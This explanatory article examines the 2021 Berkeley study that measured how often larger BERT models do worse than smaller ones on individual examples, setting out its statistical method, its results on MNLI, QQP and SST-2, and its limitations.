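# Are larger language models better on every example? The 2021 study by Zhong, Ghosh, Klein and Steinhardt

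## The question and the experiment

Larger language models are more accurate than smaller ones on average, but they are not better on every example. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) compared five sizes of the language model BERT. The largest had an overall accuracy 2 to 10 percentage points higher than the smallest, but it was worse on at least 1 to 4% of examples, depending on the task.

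A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text, and its size is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, it has. Researchers usually compare models on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples, each a test item with its correct label. Accuracy is the share of examples that a model labels correctly, and on most benchmarks it rises as models grow. Zhong, Ghosh, Klein and Steinhardt, all at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether larger models do better on every example or get worse on some while improving on more.

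Accuracy alone cannot show whether a larger model is better on every example. Suppose a small model labels 740 of 1,000 examples correctly and a large one labels 840 correctly. The large model may have kept all 740 and added 100, gained 140 and lost 40, or gained 260 and lost 160. Accuracy rises by ten points in each case because the change equals the gains minus the losses. A team that switches to the large model therefore cannot tell from the two scores whether it fails on some inputs that the small model got right.

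### Earlier evidence

Before 2021 the evidence was indirect and mixed. Some of it came from work on robustness, meaning how well a model's accuracy holds up on data unlike its training data. A model that improves on both familiar and unfamiliar data might be improving everywhere. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested robustness on seven datasets and found that BERT and its relatives usually lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar data than older kinds of language model. Desai and Durrett (2020) saw something similar in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. They trained models on one collection of sentence pairs and tested them on another, where BERT reached 73.5% accuracy and the better of two older models reached 60.9%.

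Zhong and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that larger models hold up better, which is more than either shows. Desai and Durrett compared BERT and a close variant, at 110 million parameters each, with older models that had 4 million parameters or fewer and no general training on text beforehand. The models differed in both size and training, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two sizes of BERT and reported that the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar data was no smaller for the larger one. The larger one still usually scored higher on the unfamiliar data, but in one test of sentence similarity its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the correct ratings, against 0.70 for the smaller one.

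An experiment on images gave better support for uniform improvement. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured the loss of models of many sizes on each of a thousand random test images. In essentially all cases the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. They expected the same of other kinds of data, and a quick look at text sequences showed the same pattern.

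The loss in question was generative, meaning that it measures how improbable a model rates the actual pixels of an image, although Zhong and colleagues mistakenly describe it as classification loss. One small image involves 3,072 separate predictions, so its loss is already an average over many predictions, whereas an example in a classification task has a single answer. Lower loss also does not always mean higher accuracy. On two types of mathematics problem, Henighan and colleagues found larger models with worse loss but higher accuracy than some smaller ones. Their image result therefore makes uniform improvement in classification plausible but does not establish it.

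Other work found that larger models can do worse on rare subgroups. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on data that contained a misleading shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, blond men are rare, so a hair-colour classifier can rely on gender and misclassify them. As the researchers widened the network, its average error fell, but its error on the group it classified worst rose from 25.6% to over 60%. In Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates whether the bird is a land or a water species, a fairly small model had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while models large enough to fit the training data perfectly got no lower than 42.4%. The researchers attribute this to large models' ability to memorise the few training examples that break the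 shortcut while still using it for everything else.

These were image classifiers, and the harm from size appeared when training gave extra weight to the rare groups. Without that weighting, worst-group error was high at every size. Three of the four Berkeley authors and several colleagues examined ordinary training more widely in a follow-up, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021). They found that larger models did no worse on rare groups, and that on Waterbirds and one language task the larger pretrained models did better. But a group's accuracy is an average, so it can rise while accuracy on some of the group's examples falls. Finding out how many examples a larger language model gets wrong more often than a smaller one required comparing models example by example.

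### BERT and the three tasks

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns in two stages. In pretraining it learns from general text, largely by predicting hidden words. In finetuning it learns further from labelled examples of one task. Both stages involve chance, because the network starts from partly random parameter values and the training data comes in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two training runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models.

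Zhong and colleagues used three tasks. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced one of them, MNLI, which contains 433,000 pairs of sentences from ten genres of written and spoken English. The model must label each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For the pair "Impossible." and "Cannot be done.", the correct label is that the first implies the second.

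QQP consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to tell whether the two mean the same thing. For example, "What is a diet for gaining weight?" and "What is a way to gain weight?" are labeled as different in meaning. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of nine language tasks, describes SST-2 as drawn from film reviews. Each phrase or sentence in it is labeled positive or negative, and "Softheaded metaphysical claptrap" is labeled negative.

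None of the three examples looks hard. They come from an appendix where Zhong and colleagues list examples that their smallest model almost always got right and their largest almost always got wrong.

### Fifty models of each size

The study needed many copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, so the researchers pretrained their own models instead of using the public ones. They pretrained ten models at each of five sizes, each with a different seed. They finetuned every pretrained model five times on each task, using a new seed each time, which gave 50 finetuned models per size and task. Size means the number of layers and the width, which is the number of values each layer uses to represent one piece of text.

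| Size | Layers | Width | Accuracy on MNLI | Original BERT release on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINI | 4 | 256 | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| SMALL | 4 | 512 | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| MEDIUM | 8 | 512 | 78.9% | 79.6% |
| BASE | 12 | 768 | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| LARGE | 24 | 1024 | 83.8% | 86.8% |

Training settings that suit a small model can handicap a large one, so Zhong and colleagues tried nine combinations of batch size and learning rate for each task and model size. They held back a fifth of the training data to choose the best combination. For SST-2, they also pooled the official training and development data, split the pool into five parts, and tested on each part after finetuning on the other four. This gave them far more test examples than the official development set alone.

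Pretraining, with ten runs at each of the five sizes, took around 3,840 hours (160 days) on one eight-core TPU v3, a Google machine for training neural networks. All the finetuning took about 1,200 hours (50 days) more. To reduce the computation, the authors shortened BERT's usual context, the longest stretch of text that the model can process at once, from 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 128, since computation grows with the square of that length. To compensate, they doubled the training steps from one million to two million.

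The reduced context hurt the larger models more than the smaller ones. On MNLI, BASE fell 2.6 points short of the original release and LARGE 3.0, while MINI fell only 0.3 short. The study's LARGE is no more accurate on that task than the original BASE, and its lead over MINI shrinks from 12.2 points to 9.5. Zhong and colleagues reply, correctly, that accuracy still rises with size at every step, but a LARGE model with the full context might do worse than MINI on fewer MNLI examples than the study's LARGE does. This is less of a concern on QQP and SST-2, where no size fell more than 0.9 points short.

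### Why one model of each size is not enough

One way to look for examples where a larger model does worse is to finetune one BASE and one LARGE model and list the examples that only BASE gets right. On MNLI, these make up 4.5% of examples. Only LARGE is right on another 7%, so its overall accuracy is 2.5 points higher. This comparison is not enough to conclude that the larger model is worse on 4.5% of examples.

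But a list of about that length turns up even when the models are the same size. Zhong and colleagues compared BASE models that shared their pretraining and differed only in finetuning seed. Two such models disagree on about 8% of MNLI examples, but their overall accuracies differ by only 0.1 points. The disagreements must therefore split almost evenly, so each model can be right where the other is wrong on up to 4% of examples. The true share may be a little lower, since MNLI has three labels and two models can disagree while both are wrong. Disagreement between BASE models rises to 10.6% when their pretraining seeds also differ, as they in effect do in any comparison of BASE with LARGE. That allows up to about 5% in each direction, so chance could produce the entire 4.5%.

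Disagreement between runs does not shrink as models grow. With pretraining held fixed, two MINI models disagree on 7.2% of examples and two LARGE models on 8.6%. With different pretraining seeds, the figure is between 10.1 and 10.7% at every size. Overall accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points from run to run, roughly a fortieth of the disagreement on single examples. Many solutions fit the labelled data equally well, and the seed determines which one a run reaches. These solutions err on different examples but make about the same number of errors, so overall accuracy barely changes.

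Zhong and colleagues therefore used 50 models of each size to estimate instance accuracy, the probability that a model of a given size, trained with random seeds, gets a particular example right, rather than relying on one model's answer. If 45 of the 50 MINI models label an example correctly and only 10 of the 50 LARGE models do, one unlucky run is not a sensible explanation for the gap. Smaller gaps remain doubtful even with 50 runs, particularly when there are thousands of examples, so the researchers devised a random baseline and a theorem that gives a lower bound on the fraction of examples where larger models do worse.

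### Publishing predictions as well as models

Zhong and colleagues released the pretrained models, all the predictions and their code in a public GitHub repository named acl2021-instance-level. The predictions reduce to a large grid of right and wrong answers, with one entry for each combination of model size, example, pretraining seed and finetuning seed. Other researchers can look for patterns in this grid without training any models.

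They also recommended that researchers publish their models' predictions alongside the parameter values. Many papers already shared code or parameter values, but sharing every prediction was not standard. Because so many studies pretrained and finetuned models in nearly the same way, shared predictions would save others from repeating much of the computation. They added that the largest models were becoming too big for most researchers to run on even one example, so published predictions would be the only way for those researchers to study how the models perform on individual examples.

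Some evaluation projects of 2025 and 2026 do publish at this level of detail. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, and shared the logs of all 21,730 runs. Outsiders have since used such records to find errors in agent evaluation. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports four, all found from public files without running an agent.

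Releasing results for each question is not yet the norm. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that it should be, and points out that every benchmark run already produces this data. The results that do exist for single questions are hard to combine because they are stored in different places and in incompatible formats. OpenEval, a repository organised by test item, is one attempt to fix this. Another is Every Eval Ever, a common format for evaluation results of all kinds. Its contributors may leave fields blank, and according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, a model's outputs for individual prompts are optional.

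## How the method separates real losses from noise

Zhong and colleagues counted the apparent losses, then subtracted an estimate of how many noise would produce. On average, the result is no higher than the true number of losses.

### Definitions

For a given example i, let c(i) be 1 if a finetuned model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its value depends on the model's size, its pretraining seed P and its finetuning seed F. The instance accuracy of a size is the average of c(i) over all possible seeds:

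instance accuracy = E[c(i)], averaging over P and F

Write S(i) for the instance accuracy of the smaller size and L(i) for that of the larger. The instance difference is

D(i) = L(i) − S(i)

A value of −1 means the smaller model is always right and the larger always wrong. An example decays if D(i) is below zero, and the decaying fraction is the share of test examples that decay. This definition ignores the size of the loss, so an example that the smaller model gets right 81% of the time and the larger 80% counts as much as a complete reversal.

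Observing D(i) would take infinitely many training runs, so researchers instead compute a measured difference M(i), the share of larger models that are right minus the share of smaller models that are. If 45 of 50 small models and 10 of 50 large models are right, M(i) is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7.

Small negative values of M(i) are often noise, so Zhong and colleagues counted only examples where M(i) is at or below a negative threshold t, such as −0.4. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more small real losses. To turn the count into an estimate of real losses, they needed to know how many false alarms remain at each threshold.

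### The random baseline

Zhong and colleagues estimated the noise by comparing two groups of models with the same mix of sizes. They split the ten pretrained models of the smaller size into two halves, did the same with the ten larger ones, and put one half of each size in each group. For each example, the baseline difference R(i) is the share of correct answers in the first group minus the share in the second. Since both groups contain five small and five large models, any difference between them comes from the random seeds.

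Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with 12 runs of each size, three from each of four pretrained models. On one example, 5 of the 12 MINI runs and 9 of the 12 LARGE runs are correct, so M(i) is +0.33. After mixing, each group has 7 correct runs out of 12, so R(i) is 0. They repeat the calculation for every example, and the share with R(i) at or below t is their estimate of false alarms.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

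Theorem 1 states that if all the training runs are independent, then for any threshold t

decaying fraction ≥ E[ share of examples with M(i) ≤ t − share of examples with R(i) ≤ t ]

Here E is the average over many repetitions of the whole experiment with new seeds.

The proof shows that no single example adds more to the right side than to the left. A decaying example adds 1 to the count on the left. On the right, it adds the probability that M(i) ≤ t minus the probability that R(i) ≤ t, which cannot exceed 1 because it is a difference between two probabilities.

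An example that does not decay adds 0 to the left side, so the proof must show that it adds 0 or less to the right side. This means that an apparent loss of a given size or more must be at least as likely in the baseline as in the real comparison. Suppose there are 2k models of each size. The real comparison sets a group of 2k large models against a group of 2k small ones, and swapping k models between the groups produces the baseline. On this example, the large models are at least as likely to be right as the small ones, so the swap tends to lower the first group's accuracy relative to the second's or leaves the difference unchanged. A difference of t or lower is therefore at least as likely in the baseline.

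A standard argument makes this exact. Each exchanged model gets a random number between 0 and 1. A small model is right if its number is below S(i), and a large model is right if its number is below L(i), so each is right with the correct probability. Since L(i) is at least S(i), a large model is right whenever a small model with the same number would be. If each replacement keeps the number of the model it replaces, the exchange can never raise the first side's score or lower the second's.

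The baseline therefore overstates the false alarms among examples that do not decay, so subtracting it makes the estimate too low on average.

The theorem is correct, but the published proof contains two slips. Equation 7 defines the measured difference as the smaller model minus the larger, the opposite of the definition a page earlier. With that sign, the method would count gains as losses. In the last line of Appendix D, Zhong and colleagues also write that the baseline difference tends to be the higher of the two, when it tends to be the lower.

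### A worked example

Take 1,000 examples and two independently trained models of each size. The smaller models always get 940 of the examples right, and the larger ones always get 900 of those right and 40 wrong. On the remaining 60, every model of either size is right half the time, as if it were flipping a coin. The true decaying fraction is 4%. (The larger size is worse overall here, which keeps the arithmetic short and makes no difference to the theorem.)

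Comparing one small model with one large one would reveal the 40 real losses. It would also show about 15 false ones, because on a coin-flip example there is a one in four chance that the small model is right and the large one is wrong. The apparent loss rate would be 5.5% of examples.

With two models of each size and t = −1, an example counts only if both small models are right and both large ones are wrong. The expected counts are:

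| Type of example | Number | Measured difference of −1 | Baseline difference of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right at both sizes | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right when small, always wrong when large | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Coin flip at both sizes | 60 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 43.75 | 3.75 |

A coin-flip example shows a complete reversal one time in sixteen, in both the real comparison and the baseline. The 40 real losses never show up as reversals in the baseline, because each mixed group contains one small model that is right and one large model that is wrong. Subtracting the baseline share of 0.375% from the measured share of 4.375% gives a bound of 4.0%, which equals the true share of real losses.

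The bound is exact here only because the real losses are complete reversals. Suppose instead that the smaller model gets an example right 90% of the time and the larger model 60%. With two models of each size, this example adds only 0.11 to the expected count at t = −1 and 0.28 at t = −0.5, although it counts as one full decaying example. Because of partial losses like this, the true fraction can be well above the bound, and the bound tends to rise as researchers train more models.

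### Comparison with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Zhong and colleagues first used an older statistical method for handling thousands of comparisons at once. For each example, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value: the probability, if size made no difference, of a result at least this bad for the larger model. The researcher then chooses a false discovery rate q, the share of false alarms to tolerate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest share p of examples whose p-values are all below p × q, and takes p × (1 − q) as the lower bound. With q at 25%, for instance, 4% of examples would qualify only if each had a p-value below 1%, and the bound would be 3%.

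This procedure cannot work with two models of each size. Two correct answers can be distributed among four models in six ways, and only one of them gives both to the small models, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. At least a sixth of all examples would have to show this complete reversal before any could qualify. In the worked example only 4.4% of examples show one, so the procedure gives a bound of zero.

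Fisher's test uses only the results on a single example, so it misses the fact that results on most examples hardly vary between runs. The random baseline uses the whole test set to measure how often noise produces a reversal, which is on 0.375% of examples in the worked example. Zhong and colleagues also explain their method's advantage by noting that, on most examples, both model sizes are either always right or always wrong.

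The table gives the lower bounds Zhong et al. obtained on MNLI with different numbers of pretrained models per size. They chose q to get the best possible result from the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

| Sizes compared | Method | 2 seeds | 6 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINI and LARGE | Theorem 1 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| MINI and LARGE | Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| BASE and LARGE | Theorem 1 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
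| BASE and LARGE | Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With two seeds, Theorem 1 gave a bound above zero for all ten pairs of model sizes. The older procedure gave zero for every pair with four seeds, and still gave zero for two pairs with ten seeds. Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten models per size because they were relying on the older procedure. They estimate that they could have saved 80% of the pretraining computation if they had known about the new method.

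The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has the advantage of identifying the examples it counts, whereas Theorem 1 mainly gives a total. But at strict thresholds, the random baseline can also be used to list individual examples. For MINI against LARGE, 0.91% of MNLI examples have a measured difference of −0.9 or lower, compared with about 0.00001% in the baseline, so almost none of those examples can be false alarms.

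### Runs that share a pretraining seed

Theorem 1 requires independent runs, but the 50 models of each size are not independent. Each pretrained model was finetuned five times, so any quirk in a pretrained model affects all five of its finetuned versions.

The paper's appendix describes a case where this makes the theorem fail. Suppose 10% of small pretrained models get an example right after every finetuning run, and the other 90% always get it wrong. Every large pretrained model gets it right after 20% of finetuning runs. Average accuracy on the example rises from 10% to 20% with size, so the example does not decay.

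If two pretrained models of each size are each finetuned many times, there is a 1% chance that both small models are the lucky kind, and the measured difference is then 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. In the baseline, each group contains one small and one large pretrained model, so the difference can never fall below −0.5. The baseline therefore misses this false alarm at t = −0.8. In a test set made up of such examples, the expected bound would be 1% even though the true decaying fraction is zero.

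Zhong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because pretraining seeds cause little of the variation and using several of them averages out an occasional outlier. They still removed the problem by combining the five finetuned models from each pretrained model into an ensemble, which gives one joint answer. This leaves ten independent predictors per size. For MINI against LARGE on MNLI, the bound is about 4% with ensembles and 6% when all 50 runs are treated as independent.

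The lower figure is safer, but it describes ensembles of five runs, and results for single models can differ. Suppose that the ensembles in the appendix's case decide by majority vote. The small ensembles are still right 10% of the time, but the large ones are right only about 6% of the time, because at least three of five runs must be right and each has a 20% chance. The example decays for ensembles, although the larger size is better in single runs. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that ensembling slightly changes what they measure. Examples as extreme as this one are probably too rare to alter the result much.

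### Choosing the threshold

The theorem holds for any threshold fixed in advance. Zhong and colleagues instead computed the bound at every threshold and reported the highest value, which favours thresholds where luck inflated the count.

Zhong and colleagues measured the resulting bias with a bootstrap, which treats the existing data as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it. They drew ten small and ten large pretrained models, with repeats allowed, and found the best threshold for that sample. They then applied this threshold to a new sample and compared the result with the bound from the new sample's own best threshold.

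On MNLI, choosing the best threshold raised the bound by a relative 9.7% for MINI against LARGE and 14.9% for BASE against LARGE. According to the paper's text, this bias is around 10% at most, but the paper's table shows more than 10% in 13 of the 30 comparisons across the three tasks. Correcting for the bias would have little effect on the conclusions, lowering the bound from 4.0% to about 3.6% for MINI against LARGE and from 1.2% to about 1.0% for BASE against LARGE.

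### The missing confidence interval

A more serious limit is that the bound holds only on average over repetitions of the experiment, so the bound from any one experiment can exceed the true value. In the worked example, 6 coin-flip examples might show a reversal in the real comparison and only 2 in the baseline, which would give a bound of 4.4%, above the true 4%. Zhong and colleagues give no confidence interval to show how far off their figures might be.

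Meinshausen and Rice (2006), in *Estimating the proportion of false null hypotheses*, had already provided such a guarantee for a similar problem: estimating how often small objects at the edge of the solar system pass in front of stars. Their data would involve about 100 billion tests a year, and they needed to know how many tests reflected a real event, but not which ones. They too subtract the number of positives expected by chance from the number observed at every threshold. But they also subtract a safety margin, chosen so that chance has less than, say, a 5% probability of exceeding it at any threshold. Their bound is therefore at or below the truth with 95% confidence, even after the researcher has picked the best threshold.

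Their method does not apply directly to the BERT models. It assumes that p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no real effect, so it allows for a sixth of examples to have a p-value of 1/6 or lower by chance. With two seeds per size, it would give zero in the worked example, as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does.

It also requires independent tests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why training seeds violate this requirement. When a model samples a new answer to each question, its luck on one question is independent of its luck on the next. A training seed affects the model's answers to all questions together, so errors can go in the same direction and may not cancel. Theorem 1 still holds, because averages add up whether or not the examples are independent, but a confidence interval becomes harder to calculate.

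### Noise in average scores and in repeated answers

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 pretrained copies of BERT-Base and the Multi-Bootstrap, a procedure that does provide confidence intervals for average scores. It resamples the pretraining seeds and the test examples, allowing repeats in both, and recomputes the average score. The spread of the results over many draws shows how uncertain the average is. If several finetuning runs share a pretraining seed, the procedure averages over them first, much as Zhong and colleagues combined theirs.

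Sampling the test examples matters when a conclusion is meant to hold beyond one test set. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT. When they sampled both seeds and test items, the difference had a p-value of 0.132, too weak to count as evidence. Sampling only the seeds lowered it to 0.005, which would have looked convincing. Theorem 1 also treats the test set as fixed, so its bound applies to the examples in that set, not to language in general. The Multi-Bootstrap, however, compares only averages, so it can't detect losses on some examples when gains on others outweigh them.

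More recent work on evaluation noise also deals mostly with averages. Wang distinguishes noise caused by variation in a model's answers from noise caused by the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions, the variation in their answers usually causes more of the noise, so averaging over repeated answers helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that score near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be told apart by a simple comparison. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated answers reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

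Retraining models to study the effect of seeds takes a lot of compute, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for an alternative. They trained 20 models of a billion parameters each, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more between the last saved versions of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order, where 1 is a perfect fit). A developer can therefore estimate the noise in a benchmark score from one run. Using a single run to count decaying examples would be risky, because its saved versions share a seed and so are not independent.

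Repetition takes much less compute when the noise comes from variation in a finished model's answers, and the older statistical procedure then works well. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 benchmark questions 50 times each. With 50 answers per model to each question, the smallest possible p-value from Fisher's test is about 1 in 10²⁹. Xu and Wu used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 5% and counted only changes of at least 20 percentage points.

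A later study checked for false alarms by pooling the 100 answers to each question from two models, dividing them at random into two sets of 50, and repeating the analysis. This resembles the 2021 study's random baseline, except that each set need not contain equal numbers of answers from both models. In at least 95% of 1,000 such shuffles, no question showed a reliable change. In the real data, the average score on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while 11.3% of the questions reliably improved and 8.3% reliably got worse. These figures compare particular trained models, whereas a claim about model size in general, like the one Zhong and colleagues make, requires training several models of each size.

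## What the measurements showed

On MNLI, ensembles of LARGE models did worse than ensembles of MINI models on at least 4.0% of examples. A looser calculation, which treats all 50 runs of each size as independent, gives 5.9%. For QQP and SST-2, Zhong and colleagues published only the looser calculation.

| Task | Accuracy gain, MINI to LARGE | Examples that improve | Examples that decay |
|---|---|---|---|
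| MNLI | 9.5 points | at least 21.4% | at least 5.9% (4.0% with ensembles) |
| QQP | 3.7 points | at least 10.7% | at least 3.6% |
| SST-2 | 2.0 points | at least 5.7% | at least 2.0% |

Ensembles would probably lower the QQP and SST-2 figures too. If they shrank in the same proportion as the MNLI figure, they would be about 2.4% and 1.4%, within the range of 1 to 4% given in the paper's abstract.

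Models also do worse on some examples than models one size smaller. Five sizes and three tasks give 30 possible comparisons, and the looser bound is above zero in all of them. The lowest is 0.8%, on SST-2. On MNLI, moving up one size worsened performance on at least 2.1% to 3.3% of examples, depending on the step.

All these figures come from test data that resembles the training data. Zhong and colleagues also ran their models on data less like the training data, including sentence pairs designed to make common shortcuts fail, but they did not report decaying fractions for it.

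### Shares of examples and points of accuracy

On MNLI, the improving share minus the decaying share is 15.5 points, but accuracy rose by only 9.5. The two figures can differ because an example counts equally toward its share whether it changed slightly or reversed completely, while a slight change affects overall accuracy far less. Both shares are also lower bounds, so their difference could be too high or too low.

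The ensemble results give a rough estimate of the accuracy lost. The measured difference was −0.4 or lower on 4.22% of MNLI examples. It was −0.9 or lower on 0.91%, including the 0.48% where all ten MINI ensembles were right and all ten LARGE ensembles were wrong. Even if each loss was only as large as its threshold, LARGE lost about 2.2 points of accuracy on these examples. A little of that is noise, since 0.35% of examples reach −0.4 in the random baseline. LARGE therefore lost around 2 points on some examples and gained more than 11 on others.

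The 4.0% is a minimum because the method misses many small losses, so LARGE may also be worse than MINI on some of the other 96% of examples. The bound was still rising when the researchers ran out of models, from 3.7% with eight pretrained models per size to 4.0% with ten.

Lower bounds are also hard to compare. Zhong and colleagues observe that a larger size difference usually means more decaying examples. On MNLI, the looser bound is 2.1% from BASE to LARGE and 5.9% from MINI to LARGE. But a larger size difference may also make each loss bigger and so easier to detect, which would raise the bound even if the number of decaying examples stayed the same. For the same reason, we can't conclude from the table that decay is more common on MNLI than on SST-2.

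### Are the labels wrong?

Some of the larger model's apparent losses could come from labeling errors in the test set. A correct answer to a mislabeled example counts as wrong, so a larger model that is more likely to answer correctly will seem to do worse.

To test this explanation, the first author, Ruiqi Zhong, checked the labels of 100 examples per task without knowing which of two groups each came from. Each example was equally likely to come from the group with a measured difference of −0.9 or lower, which MINI almost always gets right and LARGE almost always gets wrong, or from the rest of the test set. "Fine" means the label was debatable but reasonable.

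| Task and group | Correct | Fine | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, decaying | 66% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| MNLI, control | 86% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| QQP, decaying | 60% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| QQP, control | 87% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| SST-2, decaying | 55% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| SST-2, control | 88% | 4% | 0% | 6% |

Bad labels are more common among the decaying examples, but most of the labels there are correct. In one correctly labeled MNLI example, "He slowed" implies "He stopped moving so quickly". In a mislabeled one, the first sentence calls azure, a sweet porridge, "a more unusual dish", but is labeled as implying that azure is "a common and delicious food". LARGE almost never gives that answer, so its answers are nearly always scored as wrong.

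SST-2 received many "unsure" verdicts because many of its items are sentence fragments and some express no clear opinion. For example, "fathom" and "crime drama" are both labeled negative.

Label errors cannot explain all the losses. Zhong checked 50 examples from the group with the most extreme losses, which makes up 0.91% of MNLI examples, and found that 33 of them (66%) had correct labels. At that rate, correctly labeled losses from this group make up about 0.6% of the test set, far more than noise alone would produce. The 66% could be off by about 13 points because the sample was small, but even 53% would leave about 0.5% of the test set. The researchers did not check the labels of milder losses, which make up most of the 4%.

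Another weakness is that the authors judged the labels themselves. The second author, Dhruba Ghosh, repeated the procedure and reached the same qualitative result, but the paper does not report how often the two agreed. They could not favour the decaying examples, because they did not know which group each example came from, but they could still have been too lenient with both groups. In one QQP pair, one question asks whether there will be a civil war if Trump "doesn't become president", and the other asks the same in case he "becomes president". The pair is labelled as having the same meaning, and the published list marks that label as correct. A stricter judge would lower the 0.6%, but nearly all of the 33 approved MNLI labels would have to be wrong for the figure to come close to zero.

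Zhong and colleagues read through the correctly labelled losses and found no interpretable pattern. They showed that LARGE has real weaknesses relative to MINI, but did not identify the kinds of input where these occur. They suggest adding information to each example, such as whether it involves numbers or negation and how much people disagree about its label, so that researchers can search for patterns systematically.

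### Momentum

The researchers also asked whether an example that improves from one model size to the next tends to keep improving, a pattern they call momentum. Across all MNLI examples, the change from MINI to MEDIUM did not correlate with the change from MEDIUM to LARGE.

That result is misleading because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If MINI always gets an example wrong and MEDIUM always gets it right, LARGE cannot improve on MEDIUM. MEDIUM's accuracy also enters both changes with opposite signs, so a lucky set of MEDIUM runs makes the first change look too large and the second too small. Both effects lower the correlation and can hide a positive relationship.

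Zhong and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by MEDIUM's accuracy (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and calculated the correlation within each group. The correlation for MINI, MEDIUM and LARGE was positive in all ten groups, and the highest was 0.33. For SMALL, MEDIUM and BASE, the highest was 0.40.

Since MEDIUM's accuracy hardly varies within a group, a positive correlation means, surprisingly, that LARGE tends to do better on the examples in that group where MINI did worse. Suppose MEDIUM gets each of two examples right 35% of the time, while MINI gets the first right 10% of the time and the second 60%. Accuracy rises from MINI to MEDIUM on the first example and falls on the second, and LARGE will tend to do better on the first.

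Momentum is common but weak. Zhong and colleagues calculated 120 such correlations, from four sets of three model sizes on each of three tasks. Of these, 116 are positive, one is zero, and three are slightly negative. But a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the later change, and most of the correlations are lower. They are weakest where MEDIUM is almost always right or almost always wrong, which is where most examples fall. Momentum therefore does little to help predict what a larger model will do on a particular example.

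The paper also claims that momentum is stronger between sizes that are closer together. The correlation for SMALL, MEDIUM and BASE is higher than for MINI, MEDIUM and LARGE in all ten groups on MNLI and in nine on QQP, but in only four on SST-2, so the claim does not hold for every task.

### How much of the error is random

A model size can have a high error rate because its models consistently fail on the same examples, or because each training run fails on different ones. To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues split the error on each example into a systematic part and a random part. If a is the instance accuracy, then

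error = 1 − a = (1 − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how wrong the models are on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the result changes from run to run. An example that every run gets wrong has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. If 80% of runs get an example right, the error of 0.2 consists of 0.04 squared bias and 0.16 variance.

The variance comes from both pretraining and finetuning. Suppose half the pretrained models get this example right after 90% of finetuning runs and the other half after 70%. The difference between the halves contributes 0.01, which is the pretraining variance. The remaining 0.15 is finetuning variance, the variation between runs that start from the same pretrained model.

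Averaged over all MNLI examples, the results for the smallest and largest models were:

| Size | Squared bias | Pretraining variance | Finetuning variance | Sum | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINI | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.256 | 25.7% |
| LARGE | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.161 | 16.2% |

Squared bias, pretraining variance and finetuning variance add up to each model's error rate, apart from rounding. LARGE makes far fewer errors than MINI, almost entirely because its squared bias is lower. Its pretraining variance is also lower, but its finetuning variance is higher and makes up 27% of its error, compared with 14% of MINI's.

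Comparing averages could be unfair to small models, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary. Zhong and colleagues therefore also compared examples with the same squared bias. Larger models usually still had more finetuning variance, and LARGE had less pretraining variance than BASE. These two results are not independent when the models' answers are either right or wrong. Examples with the same squared bias then have the same instance accuracy, and so the same total variance. If finetuning accounts for more of it, pretraining must account for less. The researchers found the same trend when they repeated the analysis with the probability that each model gave to the correct label, where squared bias does not fix the total variance.

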